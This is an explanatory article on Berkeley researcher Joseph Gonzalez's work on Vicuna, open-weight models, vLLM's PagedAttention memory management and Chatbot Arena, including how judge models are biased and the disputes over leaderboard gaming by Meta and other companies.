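# Joseph Gonzalez on open models and open, community-driven AI evaluation

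## Vicuna and Gonzalez's case for open models

Joseph E. Gonzalez is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-director of its Sky Computing Lab. He helped lead the groups behind Vicuna, an early chatbot that anyone could download; vLLM, a program for running language models; and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. He has worked on open software for most of his career, but in 2023 he publicly bet that the best AI models would stay closed.

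Gonzalez works on systems, the software that spreads machine learning over many computers and keeps it running. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2021), he earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2012 under Carlos Guestrin and turned his thesis work into a company, GraphLab (later Turi), which Apple bought. He joined the Berkeley faculty in 2016 and became a founding member of two laboratories there, first RISE (for real-time, intelligent, secure and explainable systems) and then Sky, which works on cloud computing. In 2020 he co-founded another company, Aqueduct, with his former student Vikram Sreekanti. Sreekanti is now chief executive of RunLLM, which sells AI agents for technical support, and Gonzalez is its chief AI officer.

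Vicuna and Chatbot Arena came out under the name LMSYS (Large Model Systems). Gonzalez leads it, according to AI Council's conference biography, *Joseph Gonzalez*; RunLLM calls him an adviser. He gave his fullest account of its early work in an August 2023 podcast interview, SuperDataScience's *Vicuña, Gorilla, Chatbot Arena and Socially Beneficial LLMs, with Prof. Joey Gonzalez*. He said the group set up LMSYS around the time of Vicuna's launch as an umbrella for students and collaborators at several universities, somewhat separate from any single Berkeley lab.

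### What counts as open

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set during training. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on its developer's machines, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's product or paid interface.

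"Open source" ought to mean more than open weights. In *Open Language Models*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) reserves the term for models whose makers also release the training data and code, so that others can study or repeat the work. His examples are mostly from non-profit and research groups, such as OLMo from the institute Ai2. He lists Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi as open weights only. James Landay of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) argued in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) that weights alone don't let outsiders see how the developer built a model or why it behaves as it does, and that releasing only the weights should be called "open distribution". Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with the information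 about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

In 2023 Gonzalez, like most people in the field, called any downloadable model "open source", and his forecast below is about open-weight models.

### How Vicuna came about

Vicuna built on the work of two other groups. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, which had been trained on a great deal of text but not for conversation. A Stanford team under Guestrin, Gonzalez's former adviser, then made Alpaca. The team used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 sample instructions and answers, then fine-tuned LLaMA on them, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour. The team also published its training scripts. Gonzalez told SuperDataScience that his students thought they could do better with better data.

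They found it on ShareGPT, a website where people posted ChatGPT conversations they had enjoyed or found useful. The students downloaded about 70,000 of these, some 800 megabytes, through the site's public interface. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the team's announcement of 30 March, describes what they did next. They stripped out the web formatting, filtered out inappropriate and poor samples, and split long conversations into pieces short enough for the model. They altered Alpaca's scripts so that the model learned only from the chatbot's side of each conversation, and raised the maximum length of text it could take in from 512 tokens (word fragments) to 2,048.

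Training the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna took a day on eight Nvidia A100 chips and cost about $300. The students cut the cost from around $1,000 by renting "spot" machines, spare cloud capacity that is cheap because the provider can take it back at any moment. They used a program called SkyPilot to move the job whenever that happened.

The famous $300 figure is easy to misread because it leaves out the cost of training LLaMA-13B, the model Vicuna was built on. Meta had already paid for that, and it was nearly all of the work. Training Vicuna took eight chips one day, or 192 chip-hours, while LLaMA-13B had taken 135,000, about seven hundred times as many. Gonzalez was open about this and about how little of the work was his own. The announcement lists nine students as the team and him as one of three advisers, alongside Ion Stoica and Eric Xing, and he described the project as "kind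 of a hack over a few days" during spring break.

The result still surprised people. With OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna reached roughly 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality, in a test the team called "fun and non-scientific". A memo then circulating inside Google concluded that the big companies had no moat, meaning no lasting advantage over open competitors. Gonzalez concluded nearly the opposite, that Google did have a moat and that it was data. His evidence was partly Vicuna itself and partly Koala, another Berkeley chatbot from the same weeks, which ranked lower because, as far as he could tell, its makers had left the HTML tags in the data. One comparison between two student projects is weak evidence, but his belief that good data is scarce and decisive reappears in his forecast.

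The Vicuna team released the code under a permissive licence but limited the weights to non-commercial use, citing LLaMA's licence, OpenAI's terms for data from its models and ShareGPT's privacy practices. They had no plan to release the conversations. By Lambert's definitions, Vicuna was therefore an open-weight model with open code, but not an open-source model.

Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which makes it an example of distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Distillation became a political dispute in 2026, as American policymakers worried about Chinese models that were catching up with American ones. In July, twenty-five companies and organisations signed NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter defending distillation as a widely used technique and asking for narrow legal action against "unlawful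 efforts to extract value from closed models". Vicuna would be hard to classify by that test, because the students gathered conversations that users had chosen to publish but still treated OpenAI's terms as binding on the result.

### The Llama 2 statement

The licence problem eased in July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2 on terms that businesses could work with. Jon Krohn, the podcast's host, told Gonzalez that his own company was switching to it; Vicuna's licence had ruled Vicuna out. ("Very good choice," Gonzalez replied.)

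Gonzalez signed a three-sentence statement that Meta published in support of its approach. The signatories supported "an open innovation approach to AI" because it gives everyone a stake in how AI develops, brings "visibility, scrutiny and trust", and would let everyone benefit from the technology. The other signatories include the investors Marc Andreessen and Reid Hoffman, executives from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and a fair number of academics, among them Xing, his fellow adviser on Vicuna. Free models are good business for people who sell chips or fund start-ups, so the number of signatories is only weak support for the statement's claims.

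The wording is also narrow. The signatories endorsed opening "today's Llama models", made no promise about stronger future models, and did not discuss risks. The interview a month later is a much better guide to Gonzalez's own views. He praised Meta for developing its models ethically and for writing about how it did so, said that Berkeley would start working more closely with the company, and admitted that Llama 2's early scores as a chatbot had disappointed him.

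### A bet he hoped to lose

About an hour into the interview, Krohn asked for the pros and cons of open and closed models. Gonzalez, who favors open models, began with the case for them. He said openness is "critical to advancing the field, to advancing research", and that Berkeley's labs had always tried to release working software along with their papers.

Gonzalez said that training the underlying model is expensive. Teaching it to behave is also expensive, because the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, needs people to judge its answers throughout training. He suspected that GPT-4 was so pleasant because experts had written out replies to hard questions. Once fine-tuning had become cheap, he thought, running the model for its users was the larger expense.

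If he had to bet, he said, the technology would go the way of web search. A search engine also needs an enormous amount of data, which its owner must keep fresh, along with computing power, skilled engineers and "a lot of safety systems". The outcome there was a handful of large closed engines, some regional ones, and open-source search software that companies use inside their own products. He expected the same pattern for language models. (Safety came into this answer as one more cost. He did not offer it as a reason to keep weights private.)

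He left open models a good deal of room below the top:

- specialised models that their users control, such as one that gives students feedback on Python exercises;
- single steps in a larger job, where a commercial model breaks "book my flight" into parts and hands each to a small model like those of Gorilla, his group's project on models that operate other software;
- languages and regional markets that the giants neglect;
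- everyday work, such as summarising email, that doesn't need the best model in the world;
- research at small scale, whose lessons the big companies might then adopt.

Gonzalez said in the interview that people just starting to experiment should use GPT-4 or Claude rather than an open model.

"I would love it if I was wrong," he added, and he named three developments that could make him wrong. Models might become vastly cheaper to develop, maintain and run. They might shrink, although he doubted how far anyone can compress human knowledge. Or improvements might start to accumulate, as they do in open-source software, where one person can improve another's code and hand it back. Vicuna was a small example of this, since Berkeley improved a model that Meta had released, but Gonzalez saw no sign that people could go on fine-tuning a fine-tuned model and keep gaining. His students had tried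 something close to it with Gorilla, teaching one model to use more and more programs, but too much of this training made the model worse. This is called catastrophic forgetting. New training overwrites old skills, so the developer has to train on the old data again as well. He thought sharing computers among volunteers would probably not be enough to get around the problem.

High costs explain why only rich organisations can build the best models, but not why those organisations would keep the weights to themselves. Gonzalez relied on his comparison with search to explain that, though he granted that the comparison was loose, since language models had captured public interest much faster than search had.

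### The bet in late 2026

On the central point he was right. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and, for each major open-weight release, looked back to the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026 the best model overall was closed, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points. The best open-weight one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best from an American company, was 177 days behind. Measured on the day the weights came out, the lags look like this:

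| Open-weight model | Maker | Released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar lag on its own index, averaging four months since January 2026. Both figures probably understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions, which developers can't train for, on purpose or by accident. Raschka also points out that the closed labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

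Still, Gonzalez had not said how large the gap was, and most people would not take "like web search" to mean a lag of about three months. The gap was far larger when he spoke. The research firm SemiAnalysis gave the largest version of Llama 2 a combined score of 39.9, compared with 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was by then no longer OpenAI's best model.

He was right that companies with capital would pay for the large models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than two hundred times as many as the larger Vicuna, and is too large to train over spring break. But Moonshot, Alibaba and Amazon gave away the weights of models they had paid to train, and this is where his forecast went most wrong. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, and releasing weights also has political backing in China. On a summer 2026 episode of Interconnects, his newsletter and podcast, Lambert noted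 that Xi Jinping had just committed China to openness as a strategy. Public money has paid for a few models too. A Swiss consortium trained one on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code, which is closer to what a Berkeley professor might have hoped for, but the model isn't among the leaders.

Open models have filled the lesser roles he gave them, in some cases more successfully than his analogy with web search would suggest. Mozilla's examples include a New Zealand broadcaster's speech models for te reo Māori, the sort of neglected language he had in mind. Half of the developers in Mozilla's survey use open and closed models together. But on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many different models, eight of the ten models with the most traffic in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. Web search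 has nothing comparable. Some caution is in order because Mozilla campaigns for open source and signed the July letter on open weights, and OpenRouter's figures leave out everyone who goes straight to ChatGPT or Claude.

Neither cheaper models nor smaller ones have overturned his forecast, though both were expected to. By Mozilla's count, the lowest price for a model at the level of the original GPT-4 fell about sixtyfold in 45 months, but the best models kept improving. According to Interconnects, a capable open model cuts the cost of a task once it can do that task, while the best closed models go on to harder and more valuable ones. Models have also shrunk, but the best one that fits on a single chip still scores 23 points below the leader on Artificial Analysis's main index.

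Accumulation, the condition Gonzalez discussed most, has hardly happened in the form he meant. When his own Vicuna team released a new version in August 2023, for example, they started again from Llama 2 instead of building on the existing Vicuna. Published ideas do accumulate, and Landay credits them with nearly every major advance in model design. But developers who release weights without data give outsiders a finished model to adjust, and the next big advance still depends on someone who can afford the next big training run.

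The best evidence that he may yet lose the bet is a trend in Mozilla's report. Using data from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, Mozilla estimated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Closed models were ahead by a factor of 1.74, so at those rates open models would catch up in about eleven months. That is a simplified fit from an interested party, and Raschka's lags do not narrow steadily. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert, who wants open models to succeed about as much as Gonzalez does, expects them to take over repetitive, automated work. He gives them only a small chance of becoming the best outright. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, he thought this would require either a scientific breakthrough that stayed hidden from the leading labs or an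 end to progress at the top.

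## vLLM and the cost of running open models

In the 2023 SuperDataScience interview, Gonzalez and Krohn discussed companies that fine-tune a separate model for each customer. Gonzalez said that each model takes up memory on an expensive chip, which may hold only one or two, so he considered "the using of them" a bigger cost than fine-tuning. If he was right, downloadable weights are of little use to people who can't afford to run them.

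Serving, or inference, means running a trained model to answer users' requests. Gonzalez had worked on it for years. He co-authored Clipper, a serving system from 2017, when models were far smaller. He said the students behind Vicuna were systems students who used the chatbot partly to test their own tools. In June 2023, two months before the interview came out, the group released vLLM as open-source software.

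### Why serving takes so much memory

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it. For every token the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query with every key so far, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{t\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_t/\sqrt{d})}$$

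Here *i* is the newest token, *j* and *t* run over all the tokens up to and including it, and *d* is the length of the lists. This step is called attention, and it happens in every layer of the model. The keys and values of earlier tokens never change, so serving software stores them in the chip's memory, in what is called the key-value cache, instead of recomputing them for each new token.

Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, worked out how big the cache gets. (Gonzalez is one of the paper's nine authors.) Their example is OPT-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, the same size as the larger Vicuna. Each token needs a key and a value, each 5,120 numbers long, in each of 40 layers, at two bytes per number:

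2 × 5,120 × 40 × 2 bytes = 819,200 bytes, or 800 KB

Each token, a word or part of one, takes up 800 KB in the cache. The longest text OPT can handle, 2,048 tokens, needs 1.6 GB. On an Nvidia A100 chip with 40 GB of memory, the model's weights take up 26 GB, and the team had 12 GB left for the cache, enough for about 15,700 tokens.

Those 12 GB largely determine the cost of an answer. To produce each token, the chip has to read all the weights, and most of its computing power sits idle meanwhile. If it works on thirty conversations together, it can read the weights once for all thirty, so each conversation gets cheaper as more of them fit in the cache.

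Earlier systems could fit few conversations on the chip at once. They kept each conversation's cache in one unbroken stretch of memory, as most machine-learning software requires, and because nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be, they set aside room for the longest possible one. With 2,048 tokens reserved for each, seven conversations fill the chip. Most conversations are much shorter, and one that ends after 300 tokens leaves about 1.4 GB of its reserved memory unused. The space a conversation does eventually need also sits empty until the text reaches it, and reservations of different sizes leave gaps between them. Kwon and colleagues found that only 20.4 to 38.2 per cent of the cache memory in existing systems held tokens.

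### How PagedAttention works

Operating systems solved a similar problem in the 1960s. An operating system doesn't have to find one unbroken stretch of memory for a program. It hands out small pages of equal size, wherever there is room, and keeps a table of where each page is. PagedAttention does this with the key-value cache. The example in the paper uses blocks with room for four tokens and a prompt of seven:

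1. vLLM divides the cache memory into equal blocks before any request arrives.
2. The prompt comes in and needs two blocks. vLLM gives it numbers 7 and 1, which are not neighbours.
3. In a lookup table, vLLM notes that this request's first block is number 7 and its second is number 1, and how many places in each are full.
4. The first new token goes into the one empty place left in block 1. The next token finds both blocks full, so vLLM takes another free block, number 3, and adds it to the table.
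5. Whenever the model needs the earlier keys and values, the software looks up the blocks in the table and fetches them one by one. The model's output is as accurate as before.
6. Once the answer is complete, all three blocks are free for other requests.

The only memory still wasted is the unfilled end of each request's last block. vLLM's blocks normally hold 16 tokens, so each request wastes at most 15 token slots, or about 12 MB, while the old method could waste more than a gigabyte. There are also no gaps between reservations, because any request can use any free block.

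The table also lets several answers share the same prompt blocks when a user asks for more than one answer to a prompt. vLLM copies a shared block only when it needs to write data for one answer into it. A company that puts the same long instructions in front of every customer's message can share the blocks for those instructions in the same way.

Paging made the attention step 20 to 26 per cent slower than in FasterTransformer, Nvidia's serving software, because it had to fetch scattered blocks. But the saved memory more than made up for this, and vLLM handled two to four times as many requests as the best earlier systems, with the same delay for users.

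The size of the gain depended a lot on what vLLM was compared with. The main rival, Orca, was not publicly available, so the team wrote its own versions. On requests as long as the ShareGPT conversations that Vicuna had learned from, vLLM could handle 2.7 to 8 times as many requests per second as a version of Orca that always reserved memory for the maximum length. It could handle 1.7 to 2.7 times as many as a version that knew the length of every answer beforehand, which no real system could. The advantage was smaller still for short requests on machines with plenty of memory, where computing speed became the limit. These results are from 2023, and serving programs have changed a great deal since.

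### From student project to standard software

Vicuna and Chatbot Arena were vLLM's first big test. In the launch post, *vLLM*, Kwon, Li and colleagues described how LMSYS had started with a server built on Hugging Face's Transformers, a general-purpose library, which became a bottleneck as traffic grew up to fivefold. From mid-April 2023 the students moved Vicuna, Koala and LLaMA to vLLM. It soon handled more than half of the Arena's requests, 30,000 on an average day and 60,000 at the peak, and LMSYS needed only half as many chips for that traffic. According to the post, Vicuna also reached "millions of users", which is hard to reconcile with 30,000 requests a day over two months. Still, halving the number of chips was a real saving for a group that relied on universities to pay for them, and it is the clearest case of cheaper serving doing what Gonzalez wanted.

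Luu reports in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* that by the summer of 2026 vLLM had more than 86,000 stars (bookmarks from users) on the code-sharing site GitHub and 5.6 million installations a month. It could run over a thousand model designs, and its developers made 1,918 changes to the code in June. Installations are a poor guide to the number of users, since automated systems constantly reinstall software. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz gave a more useful figure in *Investing in Inferact*, more than 400,000 chips running vLLM at any moment, though the firm was announcing its own investment.

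Every night, vLLM's developers test largely the same models that now lead among open weights. Luu lists DeepSeek, Kimi, MiniMax, Qwen and GLM from China, and American models from OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. The tests are new. In May 2026 the project released a version that broke OpenAI's open model on some Nvidia chips and badly slowed DeepSeek's on others, and it had to release two emergency fixes within days.

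vLLM was already out when Gonzalez named cheaper running costs as something that could upset his forecast, and it has not upset it. One reason is that closed developers can use open serving software too, and vLLM's makers count "frontier labs" among its users. Another is that PagedAttention saves memory on conversations and not on the model itself. vLLM can also run models with compressed weights, but even at half a byte per parameter, the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 come to 1.4 terabytes. That would fill eighteen chips of 80 GB each before the first user typed anything. For a hosting company with thousands of customers, vLLM makes such a model much cheaper per answer. A school or a small laboratory would still have to rent the eighteen chips or pay the hosting company.

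### Who controls vLLM

vLLM began at Berkeley, but other organisations soon helped to maintain it, among them Amazon's cloud business, IBM and Databricks. In July of that year, vLLM (2024) announced that it had started to join LF AI & Data, a foundation for open-source projects, so that "no one party will have exclusive control" over its future. In May 2025 it found a home at another foundation, when the PyTorch Foundation (2025) accepted it as a hosted project. PyTorch is the machine-learning software on which vLLM runs. The PyTorch Foundation now officially governs and administers the project, under rules it calls neutral and transparent.

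vLLM's *Governance Process* gives day-to-day power to five lead maintainers, who set the project's direction, decide when the other maintainers can't agree, and adopt changes to its technical governance. They are Woosuk Kwon, Zhuohan Li, Simon Mo, Kaichao You and Robert Shaw, who works at the software company Red Hat. Gonzalez is not a lead maintainer, but he is part of the company that Kwon, Mo and You founded together to build a business on vLLM.

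### Inferact

The company, Inferact, launched on 22 January 2026, having raised $150 million at a valuation of $800 million. Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed led the investment, and a fund belonging to Berkeley's chancellor was among the smaller investors. Mo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) signed the announcement, *Inferact Launched*, as founding members, and it names six people, including Gonzalez and Stoica. Gonzalez doesn't seem to run the company, as Lightspeed's *Inferact* lists its leaders as Mo, Kwon, You and Roger Wang. He presumably owns part of it, but the announcement doesn't give anyone's share.

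The founders wrote, "vLLM was built in the open. That's not changing," and promised that the company's improvements would go back to the community. They added that the industry needs inference infrastructure that "isn't locked behind proprietary walls". That statement, which Gonzalez signed with others, is about serving software. It adds nothing to his case for open weights, because someone could agree with it and still think that the most capable models should stay closed.

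The promise also allows Inferact to sell a closed product alongside vLLM, as many start-ups built on open-source software do. SiliconANGLE's *Inferact launches with $150M in funding to commercialize vLLM* (2026) says the announcement hints at a paid version that Inferact would run for its customers, and cites a job advert that mentions tools for monitoring, troubleshooting and disaster recovery. If Inferact did neglect the free version, others could copy the code and continue developing it, but they would have to replace many of its most experienced developers and a fleet of test machines that partners lend to the project. Luu, an Inferact employee, values the machines at millions of dollars a year.

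So Gonzalez now has a financial interest in what he recommends, although he was releasing open serving software nine years before Inferact launched. He was not entirely disinterested before 2026, either. At the time of the podcast he was vice president of product at Aqueduct, which sold hosted tools for building on language models, and Andreessen Horowitz was one of twelve donors that Kwon and colleagues thanked for supporting the vLLM research. But Aqueduct's customers often used GPT-4, so the company could do well whether or not open models succeeded, and Gonzalez was unlikely to be promoting his investments when he forecast that closed models would stay ahead. His financial interest is a better reason for caution about Inferact's own claims than about his earlier views. Inferact says, for example, that "Inference is not solved. It's getting harder." This may well be true, but a company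 selling inference also needs its customers to believe it.

### Cheaper for everyone

Software that makes models cheaper to run also makes them cheaper for fraudsters and propagandists. PagedAttention helps when a machine handles many requests together, so it does almost nothing for a person with a single dangerous question. But it lowers costs for someone generating a hundred thousand personalised scam messages as much as it does for an honest business. If scammers run the model on their own machines, no AI company can see their requests or cut them off.

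Gonzalez's name is on the 2023 paper, the launch post and Inferact's announcement, and none of the three discusses misuse. The checks that Luu describes for each new version of vLLM cover faults in the code, speed and the accuracy of answers, but not misuse. This omission is defensible because vLLM runs whatever model the user loads, much as a web server delivers whatever pages its owner puts on it, and anyone could delete a safety filter from open-source code. How much danger open weights add is a separate dispute, which peaked over SB 1047. The defence is weaker for a paid service run by Inferact, because the company would know its customers and could turn some of them away. In their announcement, the founders do not say whom they would refuse.

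## Chatbot Arena as a public test of AI models

Chatbot Arena, the website that gave vLLM its first heavy traffic, began as a check on GPT-4's grading of Vicuna. In March 2023 the students wanted to know whether their chatbot was any good, but the standard tests were little help. A model can do well on MMLU, for example, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, without being able to hold a conversation. So the students had GPT-4 grade the answers. Gonzalez told SuperDataScience that his first response after the launch was that they should check this against a human judge. The group had little money for that, so it built a website where strangers could judge for fun and ask whatever "crazy stuff" they came up with.

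### GPT-4 as a judge

LLM-as-a-judge means using one language model to grade the answers of others. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), including Gonzalez, tested how far this grading can be trusted. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that each have a follow-up. In one, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, and GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs and picked the better answer in each pair.

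Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human on 85 per cent of the first questions, and two humans agreed with each other on 81 per cent. With ties included, the figures were 66 and 63 per cent, where guessing would give 33. GPT-4 agreed with humans almost every time when one model was far better than the other, but only about 70 per cent of the time when the two were close, which is when a ranking most needs a good judge.

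In the interview Gonzalez listed three biases in GPT-4's judging, and the paper has numbers for each:

- **Order.** GPT-4 tends to prefer the answer it reads first. When the team showed it two very similar answers and then swapped them, it kept to its verdict only 65 per cent of the time.
- **Length.** The team padded 23 answers by repeating a list in different words. GPT-4 preferred the padded version twice, and GPT-3.5 and Claude preferred it 21 times each. Gonzalez said people also like longer answers, which surprised him.
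- **Its own style.** Gonzalez stated as a fact that GPT-4 prefers its own writing. The paper is more cautious. GPT-4 did give itself a win rate 10 per cent higher than humans gave it, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the team thought the data too limited to settle the matter.

A judge model's bias toward the first answer is easy to correct by asking it twice, with the answers swapped, and counting a win only when the verdicts match. This bias worked against Vicuna in its original test, where the competitor's answer came first. A bias toward the judge's own style would have favored Vicuna, because Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT. Gonzalez made this point about open models trained on such data, and suggested it as one possible reason why Llama 2 had scored worse.

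The method spread anyway. Krohn's company was already using it in 2023, and *FairJudge* (2026) lists models that researchers have since trained specifically to be judges.

### From votes to scores

A visitor to the Arena types a question and gets two answers, from "Model A" and "Model B". They can continue the conversation with both, and then vote for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that this stops people from judging a model by its reputation.

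The group first turned these votes into a ranking with Elo, the rating system from chess. Elo predicts the result of each contest from the two ratings, *R*, and then moves both ratings according to how surprising the result was. The prediction is:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

Suppose A has 1,300 points and B has 1,200. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. A's chance of winning is therefore 1/1.56, or about 64 per cent. A gains only a few points if it wins, because it was the favourite, while B would gain nearly twice as many for a win.

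Gonzalez explained that Elo suits chess because games happen all over the world, players get better or worse, and nobody wants to recalculate everyone's rating after each game. Arena, however, had all its votes in one place, and most of its models never changed. He also said Elo was "not particularly robust" and advised people not to trust a table in which every model had a rating close to 1,000. He already knew of the better alternative, the Bradley–Terry model, but joked that it wasn't as cool.

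*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which Gonzalez also co-authored, switched from Elo to Bradley–Terry. Bradley–Terry uses the same curve as Elo, but it takes all the votes together and finds the scores that make them most likely, so the order of the votes no longer matters. It can also compare models that have never been compared directly. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 above C, A should beat C about 76 per cent of the time.

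By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. To check the votes' reliability, Berkeley graduate students judged a sample of the same battles blind and looked up the facts. They agreed with the voters 73 to 83 per cent of the time, and with each other 79 to 90 per cent. Chiang and colleagues attributed the difference mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. These mistakes favoured the weaker model. Voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-3.5 Turbo in 76 per cent of battles, while the two student judges preferred it in about 83 and 89 per cent.

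The questions people ask affect the results as much as the voters do. In a small test with an AI judge, GPT-4 beat the largest Llama 2 chat model on 97 per cent of questions about programming games in Python, but on only 53 per cent of questions about films. An open model can therefore look nearly as good as a closed one if enough people ask about films.

### The July 2023 data release

On 20 July 2023 the group released 33,000 of the Arena's conversations, along with the votes. Gonzalez called the release "a nerve-wracking point" in the research and said that "releasing data is something you should do with care". The group had hoped to publish much sooner, but removing information that could identify people took time.

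The group also decided to keep offensive conversations in the data, though Arena's filters had stopped them. It included the filters' labels so that researchers could study how chatbots respond to offensive requests. Gonzalez also hoped the votes would help others train models on human preferences. He didn't say in the interview whether a developer might use the votes to train for Arena itself, which later became one of the main complaints about Arena.

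### Voters dislike refusals

Gonzalez acknowledged another flaw, which was that voters marked models down for declining to answer. Google's PaLM and Meta's Llama 2 often declined, either because they lacked the information or because they shouldn't give it. PaLM could lose to Dolly, which he called "a really bad model", because Dolly would answer anything, correctly or not. He thought developers should aim for more of this restraint, and that "these benchmarks don't pick up" on it.

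A high leaderboard rank is therefore no evidence that a model is safe, and a developer who wants a better score has a reason to make its model refuse less. Zheng and colleagues wrote that their work "largely neglects safety", and Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that safety needed a separate test. Gonzalez suggested asking voters whether declining would have been more appropriate, and dividing the Arena by subject. Separate rankings for code and other subjects followed, but a ranking for code does not reward a model for rightly refusing to help build a bomb.

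Gonzalez discussed evaluation again in December 2024 on *Gradient Dissent*, the podcast of the software company Weights & Biases. The company describes the episode as covering "vibes-based evaluation", which considers an answer's style and tone as well as its accuracy, and "democratizing model evaluation". The company's wording suits a method that asks people which answer they like. His group has since worked on identifying what drives such preferences, the subject of Lisa Dunlap's 2026 dissertation.

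### Llama 4

A public leaderboard ought to be a good check on closed labs. Voters don't need a model's weights to judge its answers, and they ask questions that its developer didn't choose. In the 2023 interview, Krohn wondered whether the eleven benchmarks Meta had published for Llama 2 were the ones with the best results. Gonzalez could point to Llama 2's disappointing scores on the Arena.

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model that entered the Chatbot Arena leaderboard in second place. But the version on the leaderboard had been tuned for conversation, and Meta never released it. In its announcement, Meta did credit the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version", as a reader pointed out on thezvi, the blog of the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

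Arena then published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with plenty of emoticons, and it fell to fifth place when the leaderboard corrected for style, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In a statement reproduced by the programmer Willison (2025), Arena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model, and promised to tighten its rules. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model* reports that the downloadable version finished behind older models such as GPT-4o.

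The check worked, though late. It probably helped that the company publishes its weights, because Arena could download the released Maverick from a public website and test it. With a closed model, Arena can test only what the developer chooses to serve.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published a much broader criticism, *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They examined two million battles and 243 models and concluded that Arena's rules favoured a few large companies. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they say so in the paper. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, later accepted the paper. Arena published a reply in its own name.

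Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 unreleased models from Meta and ten from Google on the main Arena. The counts are approximate because they identified the makers by asking the models. A company could privately test many versions and publish the score of only one. Arena answered that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that anyone could submit as many as Arena had room for. It had tested nine for Cohere. But Cohere had learned of the practice only by asking in November 2024, and the researchers found no academic lab using it, so the policy still favoured companies that knew about it.

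**Inflated scores.** Every score contains some luck, so the best of many scores will on average be too high, even if all the models are equally good. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but they put it at about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. Arena objected that the size depended on an arbitrarily chosen spread. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes came in. An 11-point gain would raise a model's chance of beating an equal opponent from 50 to 51.6 per cent.

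The researchers also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped. That is true, but it is a weak defense, because a company can exploit this kind of luck by entering several times.

Arena is probably right that the effect of luck fades. But a company can also use private tests to find the version that voters actually like best, and that advantage lasts. Arena considers this a good thing, because "a good benchmark should help people find the best model". After Llama 4, it is hard to agree without knowing what the voters liked. Arena said it had helped Meta with testing before that release, according to a press report reposted by Nexa, an internet research centre in Turin. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response didn't address this cherry-picking.

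The researchers estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of the Arena's data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7 per cent. Arena said that the paper had undercounted open models and that their true share was 40.9 per cent. Much of the difference arises because the researchers counted fully open-source models separately, at 8.9 per cent. Adding these to the open-weight models gives 38.6 per cent.

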